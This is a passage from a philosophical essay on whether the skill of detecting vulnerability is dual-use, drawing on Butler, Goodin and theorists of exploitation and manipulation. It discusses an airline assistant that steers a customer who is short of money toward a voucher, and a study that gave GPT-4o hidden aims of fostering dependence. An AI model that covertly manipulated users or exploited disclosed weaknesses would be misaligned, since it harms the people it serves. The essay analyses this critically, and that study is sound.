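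Cavarero's own book on violence, *Horrorism*, similarly stresses that whoever is open to wounding is also open to care, even though the word "vulnerable" comes from the Latin for a wound. Cavarero also distinguishes vulnerability from helplessness. Everyone is vulnerable for life, but an adult is helpless only in certain circumstances, such as when a torturer has tied him to a chair. An infant is both, which makes it her clearest example.

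Cavarero differs from Butler mainly in emphasis. She presents wounding and caring as two responses to the same person, and she doesn't need to suppose that the carer has first overcome a wish to wound. This seems truer to ordinary life. A nurse changing a dressing may be tired or bored, but there is rarely reason to think she is suppressing an urge to hurt the patient.

### When noticing fragility makes violence worse

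In the introduction to *Frames of War*, Butler writes that someone who apprehends a life as precarious will not necessarily resolve to protect it. Seeing how physically vulnerable a group is could even incite a desire to destroy them, and so lead to "a heightening of violence". This rules out an easy reading of *Precarious Life*, that people would stop hurting one another if they noticed how fragile everyone is.

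Butler attributes this possibility to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and the child psychoanalyst Melanie Klein. From Hegel, Butler takes the idea that anyone I could injure could also injure me, so discovering that we are both fragile may lead each of us to try to dominate the other first. A government at war can extend this reasoning to a whole population by presenting the people it is bombing as a threat to life, so that their deaths look like a way of keeping others alive.

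Klein argues that we want both to preserve and to destroy the people we love. A man whose wife has died may rage at her for leaving him, then turn the rage on himself and feel as if he had killed her. This aggression comes from needing someone who can leave, so it can arise without any threat of attack. Unlike the story of Jacob and Esau, Klein's account could also explain violence against the defenceless, because a parent may resent a baby precisely for its endless need.

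Klein also thought that people feel anxious for those they might destroy. Butler sees this anxiety as a basis for responsibility that doesn't require anyone to be free of destructive impulses. I depend on the other person for my survival, and I know that I could harm her, so I have a reason to protect her from my own destructiveness. The weakness, as Butler acknowledges, is that for Klein the wish to protect the other person is ultimately reducible to fear for oneself.

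*The Force of Nonviolence* (2020) returns to aggression within dependency. Butler argues that people are often hostile to those they can't do without, so interdependence isn't harmonious, and that social bonds always have a destructive potential. A politics of non-violence therefore has to put anger to use, for example in strikes, sit-ins and other forceful refusals, rather than rely on everyone becoming gentle. The 2009 book treated non-violence largely as an injured person's struggle with herself, while the later book gives much more attention to movements and institutions, and to whose lives a society thinks worth defending.

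In the passage from *Frames of War*, Butler says only that noticing precariousness *could* heighten violence. Butler does not estimate how often this happens, and describes Klein's ideas about murderous rage as speculations. So the passage supports the claim that noticing precariousness can heighten violence, but it is much weaker support for the claim that it tends to.

### Whether the face or society settles the response

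War photographs show how differently people can respond to the same exposed bodies. Butler credits pictures of children burned by napalm with helping to turn many Americans against the war in Vietnam. The photographs of American personnel abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, had a similar effect when they spread across the internet. But the soldiers who took those photographs had seen in person that the prisoners were naked and helpless, and some of the soldiers posed for the camera.

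Neither Levinas nor Butler thinks a face determines what people do. For Levinas, though, the demand not to kill comes from the face itself, and social conditions only affect how likely people are to obey it.

Butler agrees that other people make demands on us that we never chose. But on Butler's account, social conditions strongly influence whether anyone perceives those demands. Butler writes that a vulnerability has to be "perceived and recognized" before it can matter in an ethical encounter, and that nothing guarantees this will happen. A pilot who has learned to see a village as a target, for example, may not feel that he is defying a demand.

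Butler calls whatever shapes perception in this way a *frame*, a term that covers photographs, news reports and official language. A frame can leave people out altogether. A Palestinian citizen of the United States sent the *San Francisco Chronicle* obituaries for two Palestinian families killed by Israeli troops. The staff refused to print them without proof of death but said memorials would be acceptable. When the sender rewrote them as memorials, the newspaper rejected those too, saying it did not want to offend anyone.

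The way a picture is framed can also hide the person it shows. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American newspapers printed pictures of young women who had taken off their burkas. Readers saw the women's features clearly, but Butler argues that the pictures presented them as proof of American success and gave no sense of what they had lost in the war. Portraits of Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein similarly made a man's features stand for evil itself. Levinas sometimes distinguished the countenance from the face, and in his terms such pictures block the face by showing only a countenance.

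This difference changes what one would do about violence. If people hear a demand and defy it, the remedy lies mostly with each person's conscience, but if they never hear it, somebody has to change what newspapers print and who owns them. *Frames of War* adds a material side. Everyone is precarious, but political decisions leave some populations far more exposed than others to hunger, illness and violence. Butler calls this unequal exposure *precarity*. Reducing it means providing housing, food and medical care, regardless of how anyone feels about the people who receive them.

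Cavarero thinks Butler gives social norms too much weight. In her reading, Butler is always balancing the unique person against the norms that make people visible, and the norms end up dominating. Levinas meant the face to be the one thing no category could contain. If a face can be recognized only through a social category, it has lost much of its independence.

The philosopher Catherine Mills raised a related difficulty, which Butler discusses in *Frames of War*. Butler had long argued that violent norms help to form us, for instance by imposing a gender on each of us before we can object. Mills asked how someone formed by violence could respond to a call for non-violence. Butler answers that people have to keep repeating norms for them to go on shaping us, and a repetition can differ from the original. A man whose father beat him may hit his own son or resolve never to do so, and Butler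 thinks his history makes his responsibility not to repeat the violence more pressing.

The same answer works against Cavarero. Frames can also fail, as the American government found when the Abu Ghraib pictures got out, and a viewer whom the frame had prepared not to care can then see something of the person. Butler's position is less deterministic than it can sound. But it does mean that nobody can predict from the prisoners' exposure alone whether the next person to see them will help or humiliate them.

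### Can vulnerability support a duty?

Suppose a lifeguard and a murderer both learn that a man can't swim. The fact helps each of them carry out his plan, but it doesn't settle which plan he should have. This is the main objection to basing an ethics on vulnerability, and Butler's work makes it harder to avoid. If exposure permits both care and abuse, and noticing it can provoke either, it is hard to see how exposure could oblige anyone to choose care.

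In *Frames of War*, Butler concedes that precariousness "implies, although does not directly entail, certain normative consequences". The fact that life is precarious isn't enough to show that we must preserve it. Plants and stem cells are precarious too, and Butler doesn't think we have to protect all of them. Our obligations are to the conditions that make lives livable, such as shelter and medical care, rather than to life as such.

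One of Butler's replies appeals to equality. Everyone's life is precarious, so a government that treats its own citizens' lives as fragile and precious but foreigners' lives as expendable denies something plainly true of both. Butler uses the same point, that the standard has to apply to everybody, against the worry that talk of "livable" lives might help someone sort lives into those worth keeping and those worth destroying.

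This is a good argument against double standards, but it doesn't show that we should care for one another. A warlord could consistently admit that he and his enemies are equally easy to kill and conclude that he should shoot first. To show that he is wrong, Butler needs the further premise that people's lives matter equally, which doesn't follow from shared fragility. Butler does call equality a normative commitment, which suggests that Butler never meant to derive it from biology alone.

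A second reply appeals to dependence. Butler argues that I am not free to destroy another person, and not only because doing so may harm me too. I am "bound" to that person, since I could not exist as the person I am without others. But "bound" can mean that I rely on someone or that I owe them something, and the argument needs to show how the reliance creates the obligation. Reliance is also very uneven. A rich country may hardly depend on a particular village that its aircraft can reach, and an attack would wrong the villagers just as much if the country didn't depend on them at all.

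A defender of Butler could instead follow Levinas and deny that we infer the duty from a fact. Other people address us before we have formed any plans, and Butler describes moral demands as coming from elsewhere, unbidden, and often ruining our plans. On this view, the drowning man's cry is already a demand, and the lifeguard doesn't first establish that the man is vulnerable and then look for a rule. Butler's emphasis on frames undermines this reply less than it might seem to, since a demand can be valid even when we fail to hear it. But the reply won't persuade someone who doubts that there is any demand to hear.

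Butler's remarks about infants suggest a better defence. Butler says that we can't understand vulnerability as a deprivation unless we understand the unmet need. An adult can feed a hungry baby or leave it hungry, but only feeding gives the baby what it needs. A person's vulnerability leaves open what others will do, but it affects what would be good for that person. In the airline's case, being short of money makes the customer easier to steer towards the voucher, but it is also a reason why the refund would be better for her.

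This narrows the gap between the fact of vulnerability and the duty to protect, but doesn't close it by itself. Someone can know exactly what a baby or a customer needs and still not regard that need as a reason to do anything. Cruelty and fraud often depend on such knowledge, as when a swindler correctly works out how badly a widow needs her savings. The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to close the gap by arguing that we owe protection to those who are especially vulnerable to our actions.

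## The case that skill at detecting vulnerability is dual-use by nature

A debt adviser who knows nothing about a caller can give him only general advice. To help him more, she has to find out whether he is behind on the rent, whether worry is keeping him awake and whether anybody at home knows about the debt. A lender hoping to sell him a ruinous loan would like to know the same things. Unpaid rent suggests he will accept bad terms, lost sleep suggests he won't read them closely, and secrecy means nobody at home will talk him out of signing.

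### The argument from information

The argument from information generalises from cases like this one. To give help that fits a person's state, someone has to infer that state. An exploiter can use the same inference to choose whom to approach and how, and the inference itself does not determine which use is made of it. If so, anyone who builds a better detector of vulnerability helps both the adviser and the lender.

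Levinas's comparison of knowledge to a hunter's trick supports a similar conclusion, but this argument rests on a much weaker assumption. Finding out about the rent can be perfectly innocent, and the argument still holds if the information would also be useful to someone who wanted to exploit it.

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a technology that would make such findings continuously. Augmented reality glasses blend computer-generated objects into what the wearer sees, and an AI assistant built into them could see and hear everything she does. It could remind her of an errand as she passes the shop, or it could adjust a sales pitch to the look on her face. Rosenberg, who works at Unanimous AI, illustrates the second possibility with a short fictional film, *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which a husband, wife and son in a restaurant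 each see a different virtual waiter that reads their expressions to sell them more. The sales method is familiar. Rosenberg says a good salesperson talks to the customer, earns his trust and discovers his reservations instead of handing him a brochure. A surgeon should also do these things before recommending an operation.

A manufacturer can round off the point of a kitchen knife, which makes it much worse for stabbing but hardly worse for chopping onions. It is hard to see how a method of detecting vulnerability could be changed in a similar way. If it becomes less accurate at identifying people in trouble when a fraudster uses it, it normally becomes less accurate when a crisis team uses it too.

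The premise about help is the most open to doubt. A barrier at the edge of a railway platform protects drunk passengers without anyone identifying them, and an airline could show every customer the refund before the voucher. But help that treats everyone alike doesn't work when people need different things or when there isn't enough for everyone. A crisis team can't phone everyone every night, so it has to decide whom to call.

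### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an online forum has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are in serious trouble. A detector scans their posts and correctly flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. About 27% of the 67 flagged users are in serious trouble, compared with 2% of all users.

Only 27% of the users flagged are troubled, even though the detector finds 90% of troubled users, because untroubled users are far more numerous. The detector correctly flags 18 of the 20 troubled users, but it also flags 5% of the 980 untroubled ones, which is 49 people.

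Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same result. Before a flag, the odds that a user is in trouble are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a troubled user as for an untroubled one (90% versus 5%). Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 49, or about 27%. The calculation is the same whatever the purpose of the person doing it.

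A crisis team that contacted users at random would need about 50 contacts to reach one person in trouble, but fewer than four if it worked from the flagged list. A fraudster looking for the same people would save as many contacts by using the list.

The detector's mistakes, however, affect the crisis team and the fraudster differently. Missing the two users may be the crisis team's worst failure, while the fraudster will never think about them. The 49 false alarms waste some of the fraudster's calls, but they lead the crisis team to worry or embarrass 49 people for nothing.

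The fraudster and the crisis team would therefore want different settings. Suppose a stricter version of the detector flags only 9 of the troubled users and 5 of the others, so that 64% of the people on the list are in trouble. This list would be better for the fraudster, but the crisis team would miss 11 of the 20 troubled users.

So the best detector for helping differs slightly from the best detector for exploiting. This only slightly weakens the argument, because many detectors produce a score, and each user can choose their own cutoff. But it suggests that exploiters can manage with cruder tools, since someone who needs only a few victims doesn't have to find every vulnerable person.

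### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, tried to make this kind of detection available to the public through a free application called Samaritans Radar. The charity said it would give people a second chance to see worrying messages they might have missed on Twitter (Samaritans, 2014). By default, the application searched the messages of everyone a subscriber followed, using keywords and phrases drawn from research at Cardiff University (Responsible Data, 2016). When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the message and guidance on offering support.

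The alert went to whoever had subscribed, whether or not that person was a friend. A bully who followed his victim could have received an email telling him when she was at her lowest. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll vulnerable* reported that critics gave this warning at the time, and Samaritans' own account mentions possible use by bullies among the concerns people raised. The charity suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch, and closed it permanently the following March.

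The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, wrote to the charity in December 2014 in a letter that appears in Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *ICO* (2015). The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. But it understood that no complaint indicated that anyone had actually suffered damage and distress in the short time the application ran. Bullies could have used Radar's protective signal, but the case doesn't document that they did.

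The letter also mentions figures in the media suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. At that rate, a list of 67 flagged people would include two or three in real trouble, too few to be much use to a fraudster making cold calls. The false alerts would matter less to the bully, because he has already chosen his victim, only wants to know when to strike, and can read each message to check the alert.

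The bully's opportunity came from Samaritans' choice of who received the alerts. If the charity had sent them to its own trained volunteers, or to the person who wrote the message, the bully would have received nothing. But some of the people whose messages it scanned might have liked it even less if every alert had gone to the charity.

### Facebook and insecure teenagers

A charity built Radar to help people, and critics pointed out how others could misuse it. Facebook, by contrast, was accused of offering information about young people's distress to advertisers from the start. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked internal document in which Facebook executives in Australia described the company's ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the analysis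 used anonymous, aggregated data and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves.

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had identified when users aged 13 to 17 were feeling worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers. She gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an advertisement for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false.

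A newspaper's description of a leaked document and a former executive's disputed testimony don't establish what advertisers could do. Wynn-Williams's account, if true, describes plain exploitation, but Facebook's account implies that no individual teenager was ever targeted.

Even if Facebook's account is accurate, the information could be used for care or exploitation. Suppose aggregated data showed teenagers' confidence falling late on Sunday evenings. A helpline could add staff for those hours, and a cosmetics company could buy more advertising, without knowing any teenager's name. Anonymity protects people from being singled out, but it protects them less from someone who can profit from knowing roughly when and where people feel bad.

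### The gambler and the betting firm's data

UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) describes an English court case brought by an adult who had lost money gambling online. The claimant, known only as RTM, called himself a "recovering online gambling addict". He sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct for about two years from 2017. He argued that the firm had profiled him and sent him personalised marketing that fed his compulsion, so that he gambled and lost more than he otherwise would have.

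In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour on liability. He had ticked the relevant boxes, but the judge held that his gambling problem had impaired his choices too much for this to count as consent. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) overturned that decision in April 2026, holding that consent depends on what a customer did and on the information and choice he had, not on his state of mind. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), RTM received permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, so the case is ongoing.

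No court has found that the firm detected an addiction and exploited it. The trial judge called the profiling "parasitic" because it depended on gathering the data and delivering the marketing, and had no separate purpose. She was not accusing the firm of preying on customers. The firm's counsel accepted that a gambling company could not rely on its own legitimate interests to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" that he was one. The Court of Appeal noted that the judge made no finding that the firm had such grounds. RTM's separate complaint that the firm processed his data unfairly was still undecided.

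The case is more useful as an example of how ordinary business records may reveal vulnerability. The firm built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and RTM argued that its data on him revealed an addiction, or at least a gambling problem. A man who deposits more money minutes after every loss may look like an enthusiastic customer to a marketing department and like someone who needs help to a colleague responsible for safer gambling.

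A firm could concentrate its offers on addicted customers without classifying anyone as addicted, acting from malice, or being skilled at understanding people. If its software predicts only who will respond to an offer, and craving makes people respond, the software will tend to select people with cravings. The trial judge accepted that RTM's responsiveness to marketing was "intimately bound up" with his problem gambling, but it is unproven whether anything like this selection happened at Sky Betting and Gaming.

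This result supports the argument from information in one respect, since signs of vulnerability are hard to keep from a business whose accounts already contain them. But it also weakens the practical case against building detectors to protect people. If the sales software already finds problem gamblers, a firm that refuses to look for them can still sell to them but has no way to know whom to leave alone.

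### How much the argument establishes

Of the three claims that "inherently dual-use" could mean, the argument from information most clearly supports the claim of possibility, that detection can be used for either care or exploitation. The three cases support this claim less well than their fame suggests, because nobody is known to have abused Radar, the facts about Facebook are disputed and the gambling case is unfinished. Experiments in which language models use a customer's disclosed hardship against her are a clearer example of the harmful use. Few people would be surprised by the lender in the opening example either.

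The argument partly supports the inseparability claim, that the helpful capacity always comes with the harmful one. It gives a good reason to think that the inference can't be divided into a helpful part and a harmful part. But a service that helps people also requires someone to decide who receives the result and what they may do with it, and these decisions can change while the inference stays the same. For example, Radar could have sent the same alerts to other people.

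A defender of the inseparability claim can reply that information tends to outlast the intentions of whoever collected it. Someone may steal a charity's list of distressed people. A company may keep its promises for ten years, then go bankrupt and leave its records to a buyer who made none. On this view, anyone who creates such a list also supplies it to its future holders. This is a serious worry, but it depends on how often safeguards fail rather than on the nature of detection.

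The dual-use argument can't show that detecting vulnerability usually leads to exploitation. It relies on the premise that nothing in the inference that someone is vulnerable decides between help and harm. If that is true, the inference can't also push its holder towards harm. Someone who thinks detection usually ends in exploitation has to find the cause elsewhere, such as in the fact that selling to anxious people often pays better than reassuring them.

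### Whether classifying someone already wrongs them

Many people who objected to Radar thought it could do harm even when it worked as the charity intended. Some said it made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Nobody had told the people it monitored or asked for their consent. Others feared that people would start censoring their messages, and that Twitter would become less useful as a place to find company and support.

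This suggests a stronger argument. Classifying someone as vulnerable may wrong her even if no one bullies or defrauds her, because it puts her under surveillance, labels her and invites others to decide what is good for her.

Samaritans had anticipated the objection about surveillance, saying that the messages were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". In its letter, as reproduced by Information Rights and Wrongs, the regulator rejected this. Organisations must handle even public information fairly, which includes asking whether people would reasonably expect it to be used that way. A woman who writes "hate myself" after burning the dinner expects her followers to read it, but she doesn't expect a suicide-prevention charity to email them about her. They would also take an alert from a respected charity more seriously than her own words, even if she had been joking.

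Research ethicists and feminist philosophers objected to labels earlier, and *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies their work to AI systems that address users in a caring voice. The philosopher Erinn Gilson argues that calling a group vulnerable is itself a social act, which locates the problem in the group's members rather than in the relations that expose them to harm. Carol Levine and colleagues, writing about medical research, point out that using a category to decide who gets protection restricts people who don't need it (the 49 in the invented example) and leaves out people who do (the 2).

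Labels also go out of date, because particular weaknesses come and go. A person may also be hard to fool about medicine but easily hurt by a friend who stops replying. The bioethicist Florencia Luna therefore proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that accumulate and fall away with circumstances, rather than as a permanent label.

Using the label to override what a person says about herself is paternalistic. The gambling case shows how easily people can do this with good intentions. The High Court's reasoning helped RTM by treating his agreement as worth less because of his condition. The Court of Appeal objected that the law generally holds adults with legal capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones, though its main reasons concerned the wording of the legislation and the difficulty of complying with a test that depends on a stranger's state of mind. Still, a rule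 that gives less weight to a vulnerable adult's consent does not obviously help vulnerable adults, some of whom have spent years trying to get people to believe them.

Xu and colleagues also borrow the term *pathogenic vulnerability* for vulnerability that the response to a person's need creates or makes worse. An assistant designed to relieve loneliness would cause this kind of vulnerability if it crowded out friends who might have relieved the loneliness better. Radar would have done something similar if its critics were right that people would stop writing about their distress.

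The argument is convincing about Radar, which inferred that people were in trouble, recorded it and alerted others, but less so about classification in general. Suppose a teacher notices that a pupil has stopped eating lunch and concludes that something is wrong. If she asks him quietly how he is, it is hard to say that she has wronged him. It would be different if she entered "at risk" in a permanent file, told the other parents or moved him to a supervised table against his wishes. Inferring that someone is in trouble, recording it, telling others and overruling him are separate acts, and most of the wrong seems to lie in the last three.

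The objection to inferring vulnerability still has some force. The pupil knows that his teacher can see him, and he can avoid her or tell her that he is fine. The people Radar monitored had no such chance, because they didn't know about it. People usually have some control over who learns of their troubles because they choose whom to tell, and a detector that works from traces takes away part of that control. The airline customer chose to mention her finances. If the assistant had inferred them from her spelling and the age of her phone, she would have had more reason to complain, even if it had then recommended the refund.

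If the argument succeeded completely, it would establish a version of the inseparability claim: giving help fitted to a person's state would require classifying her, and classifying her would wrong her. But the wrong would be stigma or intrusion, and showing that detection demeans people would not show that it equips anyone to exploit or manipulate them. The argument would also apply to social workers and nurses as much as to software. It would not support the tendency claim, because a person can label others for decades without ever wanting to take advantage of them.

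### Recognising a situation instead of judging a person

Philosophers and computer scientists in China, one of them at the company Ant Group, published *Situating Vulnerability* in October 2026. They accept most of the labelling objection but deny that it rules out fitted help. In their view, an AI system needs only to recognise the situation it is in, without deciding what the user *is*.

Xu and colleagues contrast their proposal with two existing policies. One restricts everybody, by refusing sensitive subjects or removing warmth from every reply. They object that this takes support away from isolated people who benefit from it, and may send them to less careful systems. The other policy applies stricter rules to particular groups, such as minors and older people. They give the example of a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. She belongs to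 several groups at once, and their rules may conflict. Applying the strictest rule would restrict people with the most troubles more than anyone else.

Their alternative is the *vulnerability situation*, which combines the user's condition, the topic, the emerging pattern of the relationship and the setting, including whether the product remembers past conversations or profits from long ones. They describe five recurring kinds, concerning physical safety, emotion, belief, decision-making and attachment, and several can occur at once.

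A user might say that his neighbours are plotting against him and ask the assistant to agree. The assistant only needs to recognise that agreeing would be unsafe, not determine whether he has a psychotic illness. It can then acknowledge that he is frightened without confirming the plot. Xu and colleagues call this *minimal inference*, meaning that the system infers only what the reply requires. They add that its assessments should expire when the situation ends, that users should be able to dispute them, and that more intrusive measures should require more serious danger.

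This answers much of the labelling objection. In terms of the teacher's choices, the assistant infers something and responds to it, but doesn't open a file or tell anyone. It also treats the user's own account as evidence rather than as a symptom, which guards somewhat against paternalism. If a system can work like this, fitted help doesn't require a lasting label, and the version of the inseparability claim that rests on labelling fails.

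The proposal has two difficulties, which it partly acknowledges. It keeps group membership as a reason for extra care and treats it as indispensable for minors, because the main danger is that thousands of harmless-looking conversations will teach a child what to expect from a relationship. No single conversation shows this danger, so the system has to know or guess that the user is a child, which is a judgement about what the user is.

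Attachment raises a similar problem. Xu and colleagues say that growing dependence on an assistant is visible only across many conversations, and that the system should detect it before the user complains but must not keep a lasting classification of the user. The system could perhaps keep the conversations and reassess the user each time, but anyone else who held them could make the same assessment, so the user would be only a little safer than if the system had stored the classification.

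They also describe their framework as normative and say that current systems don't reliably meet its requirements. Researchers would have to test whether a model can respond to a situation without forming a view of the person.

Even a perfect version would answer only part of the argument from information, in which an exploiter learns whom to approach and how. If assessments really expire, nobody can compile, sell or steal the list of 67 names, and an exploiter loses much of his help in choosing victims. But an exploiter who is already in the conversation doesn't need a list. The airline's assistant could recognise that the customer is short of money, recommend the voucher for that reason and forget everything a minute later, and the customer would still have lost $270.

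For this purpose, a person's situation is, if anything, more informative than a label such as "elderly", which gives a salesman little idea of what to say next. Xu and colleagues list signs that might help a system recognise each situation, including requests for reassurance, handing over important choices, and distress when the assistant is unavailable. They intend these as reasons for care. A company that wanted to sell lonely users a more expensive subscription would look for the same distress and make its offer then.

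## The case that the wrong lies in the use and not in the skill

A friend who phones because you seem lonely and a company that times a subscription offer to your loneliness have both noticed it correctly. The argument from information is about the noticing, because it helps both of them. The opposing view is that neither wrongs you by noticing, and that the company wrongs you only when it makes the offer. The political philosopher Robert Goodin goes further, arguing that if your welfare depends on what the company does, your loneliness gives it a duty to protect you.

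### Goodin on why vulnerability creates a duty

Goodin thinks a person's vulnerability helps settle what others should do about it, though the example of the lifeguard and the murderer who both learn that a man can't swim seemed to show otherwise. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he starts from duties that hardly anyone disputes, such as those of parents to their children and doctors to their patients. A father who never wanted a child still has to feed her, so the common explanation that people take on such duties voluntarily doesn't cover every case. Goodin argues that in all these cases one person's interests depend heavily on what another person does.

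He turns this into a general principle. If your interests are vulnerable to my actions and choices, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and the more I can affect them, the stronger that responsibility is. I have it whether or not I agreed to help. If the murderer is the only other person on the beach, he has the duty the lifeguard would have had in his place. The man's inability to swim makes him easy to kill, and it is also why the murderer ought to throw him a rope.

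Goodin derives this duty from a moral principle that he takes as a premise, not from vulnerability alone. The evidence for the principle is that it explains duties people already accept. It won't persuade anyone who sincerely doubts that he owes his own children anything. For everyone else, it closes much of the gap that Butler left between fragility and obligation.

In a 1987 essay, "Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person", Goodin uses the principle to explain what is wrong with exploitation. He first rules out more obvious explanations. Exploiters needn't coerce anyone or hide what they are doing. Nor is the wrong simply that they use people, because a butcher and a baker use each other every day. You can even use a tall stranger at an outdoor concert without his consent, by letting his shadow keep the sun out of your eyes, and he has no complaint.

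Goodin concludes that exploiters play for advantage in situations where they shouldn't. A poker player may bluff his rivals, but he shouldn't play for advantage against someone who has given up doing so, can't play at all or is no match for him, or whose grave misfortune gives him his edge. If he does, he fails to protect someone vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that Goodin applies this whatever the source of the vulnerability. An employer who presses his advantage over a desperate worker exploits her whether an injustice or an ordinary downturn made her desperate.

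The airline customer fits at least two of Goodin's descriptions. She thinks she is getting advice, so she isn't bargaining. If she did bargain, she would be no match for an airline whose instructions she can't see.

On this account, a better detector of vulnerability increases its owner's obligations. A bank that can't tell which of its customers are in trouble can do little to help them specifically. Once it can tell, it has much more influence over what happens to them, so its responsibility grows. Goodin also thinks that people must do what they can to stop others from exploiting the vulnerable, as well as not exploiting them themselves. His argument is about what the bank ought to do and doesn't guarantee that the bank will do it.

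The philosopher Ruth Sample objects that Goodin asks too much. Modern communications let us learn who is starving and which strangers need an organ, so his principle would give us duties to countless people we have never met. A detector that scanned a million bank accounts would add to those duties. Sample ties the duty more closely to the people we choose to deal with, so the airline would still have it toward its customers.

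*A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* argues that a duty not to take advantage of vulnerability can't fully explain the wrong of exploitation, which lies most deeply in extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. This account fits a man who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. It fits the airline less well, because the customer could easily have refused the voucher if the assistant had told her what she was giving up.

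### Does a surgeon exploit her patient?

Plenty of people earn money from other people's needs without seeming to do anything wrong, and philosophers disagree about where exploitation begins. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) defines exploiting a person as using her or her abilities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He says that people consider this shameful for the exploiter and degrading for the victim. His definition doesn't mention an unfair price, and he holds that most of us object to exploitation even when the victim consents.

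Alan Wertheimer, in a 1996 book also called *Exploitation*, treats unfairness as essential to exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tests for it by comparing the actual price with the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's judgement or situation. A hardware shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard may fail this test, even though its customers would rather pay $30 than go without.

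Suppose a woman will die without an operation tonight, and a surgeon offers to perform it for a reasonable fee. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, which Wertheimer helped to write, denies that this is exploitation, even though the patient agrees only because her life is in danger. Wood's definition seems to imply that it is, since the surgeon earns her fee from the patient's desperation. Wood could reply that the surgeon is treating the patient's vulnerability rather than taking advantage of it. He also allows that some exploitation is innocent, as when people compete fairly.

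Wertheimer's view of this example is more convincing. McLachlan (2021) likewise holds that taking advantage of someone isn't always exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sandwich seller who profits from his customers' hunger. If that were enough to make him an exploiter, nearly everyone who sells anything useful would be one too.

A price test is less helpful when a seller charges a normal price but pressures the buyer. An undertaker might charge the going rate for an oak coffin but sell it by telling a widower that choosing pine would look as if he hadn't cared. On Wood's definition, the undertaker exploits the widower's grief. Wertheimer could object to the pressure, but the coffin might well have had the same price in a market without it.

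Their disagreement affects how much ordinary commerce counts as exploitation, and so what an assistant may sell to a customer who is short of money. But neither account gives a reason to object to the skill of noticing vulnerability. The surgeon had to find out how ill the woman was before she could either save her or overcharge her.

### What a manipulator does with a disclosed weakness

The undertaker's offence looks more like manipulation than like overcharging. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of information technology, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Carroll and colleagues quote this definition and explain that covert influence undermines autonomy because people can't consent to an influence they are unaware of, and may fail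 to resist it.

On this account, the airline wrongs its customer by hiding what it does with her disclosure. She mentions her finances so that the assistant can consider them, and she can't object to their use in promoting vouchers because she doesn't know about it. If the assistant made the same argument after telling her that it had instructions to promote vouchers, she could discount it. The advice would be just as bad, but the influence would no longer be covert.

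Robert Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), he notes that people hold beliefs, desires and emotions to certain standards. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. To manipulate someone is to try to move her away from these standards, as the manipulator understands them. The voucher reply encourages the customer to treat her shortage of money as a reason to accept $270 less, which would be a mistake even if she had read the airline's instructions.

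If the undertaker admits that he is on commission and then works on the widower's guilt anyway, Noggle can still call this manipulation, because the undertaker is trying to make a man feel guilty who has no reason to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could call it manipulation only if they found something that he concealed. Noggle's account has difficulty with an undertaker who sincerely believes that a pine coffin insults the dead. He produces the same guilt in the widower, but he thinks the guilt is appropriate, so on that account he isn't manipulating anyone.

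Both accounts refer to what the manipulator intends, which is awkward when the influence comes from software. Carroll and colleagues propose a deliberately thin notion of intent that doesn't assume the system has a mind. A system intends to influence someone if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that influence affects an objective. They also mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needn't be aware of intending to manipulate, only determined to get a result and reckless about how. That describes a sales department that tells its software to maximise upgrades and never asks how the software does it.

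The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion about exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an exploiter must gain unfairly and must believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. An airline that has never checked what its assistant tells poor customers can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

### The goal that the inference serves

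Burggraeve reads Levinas as saying that the onlooker's self-interest, or *conatus essendi*, makes another person's vulnerability tempting. The goal a chat assistant serves plays the same role, because it determines which response to a user's vulnerability is worth making.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss everyday problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or prosocial, and whether the model used personal information from a questionnaire. They illustrate the design with a user who says she feels alone and has nobody to talk to. An assistant with the hidden aim of making her dependent might offer to be the one place she comes to, and mention that it knows she is introverted. An assistant with a prosocial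 aim might support her in ways that help her run her own life.

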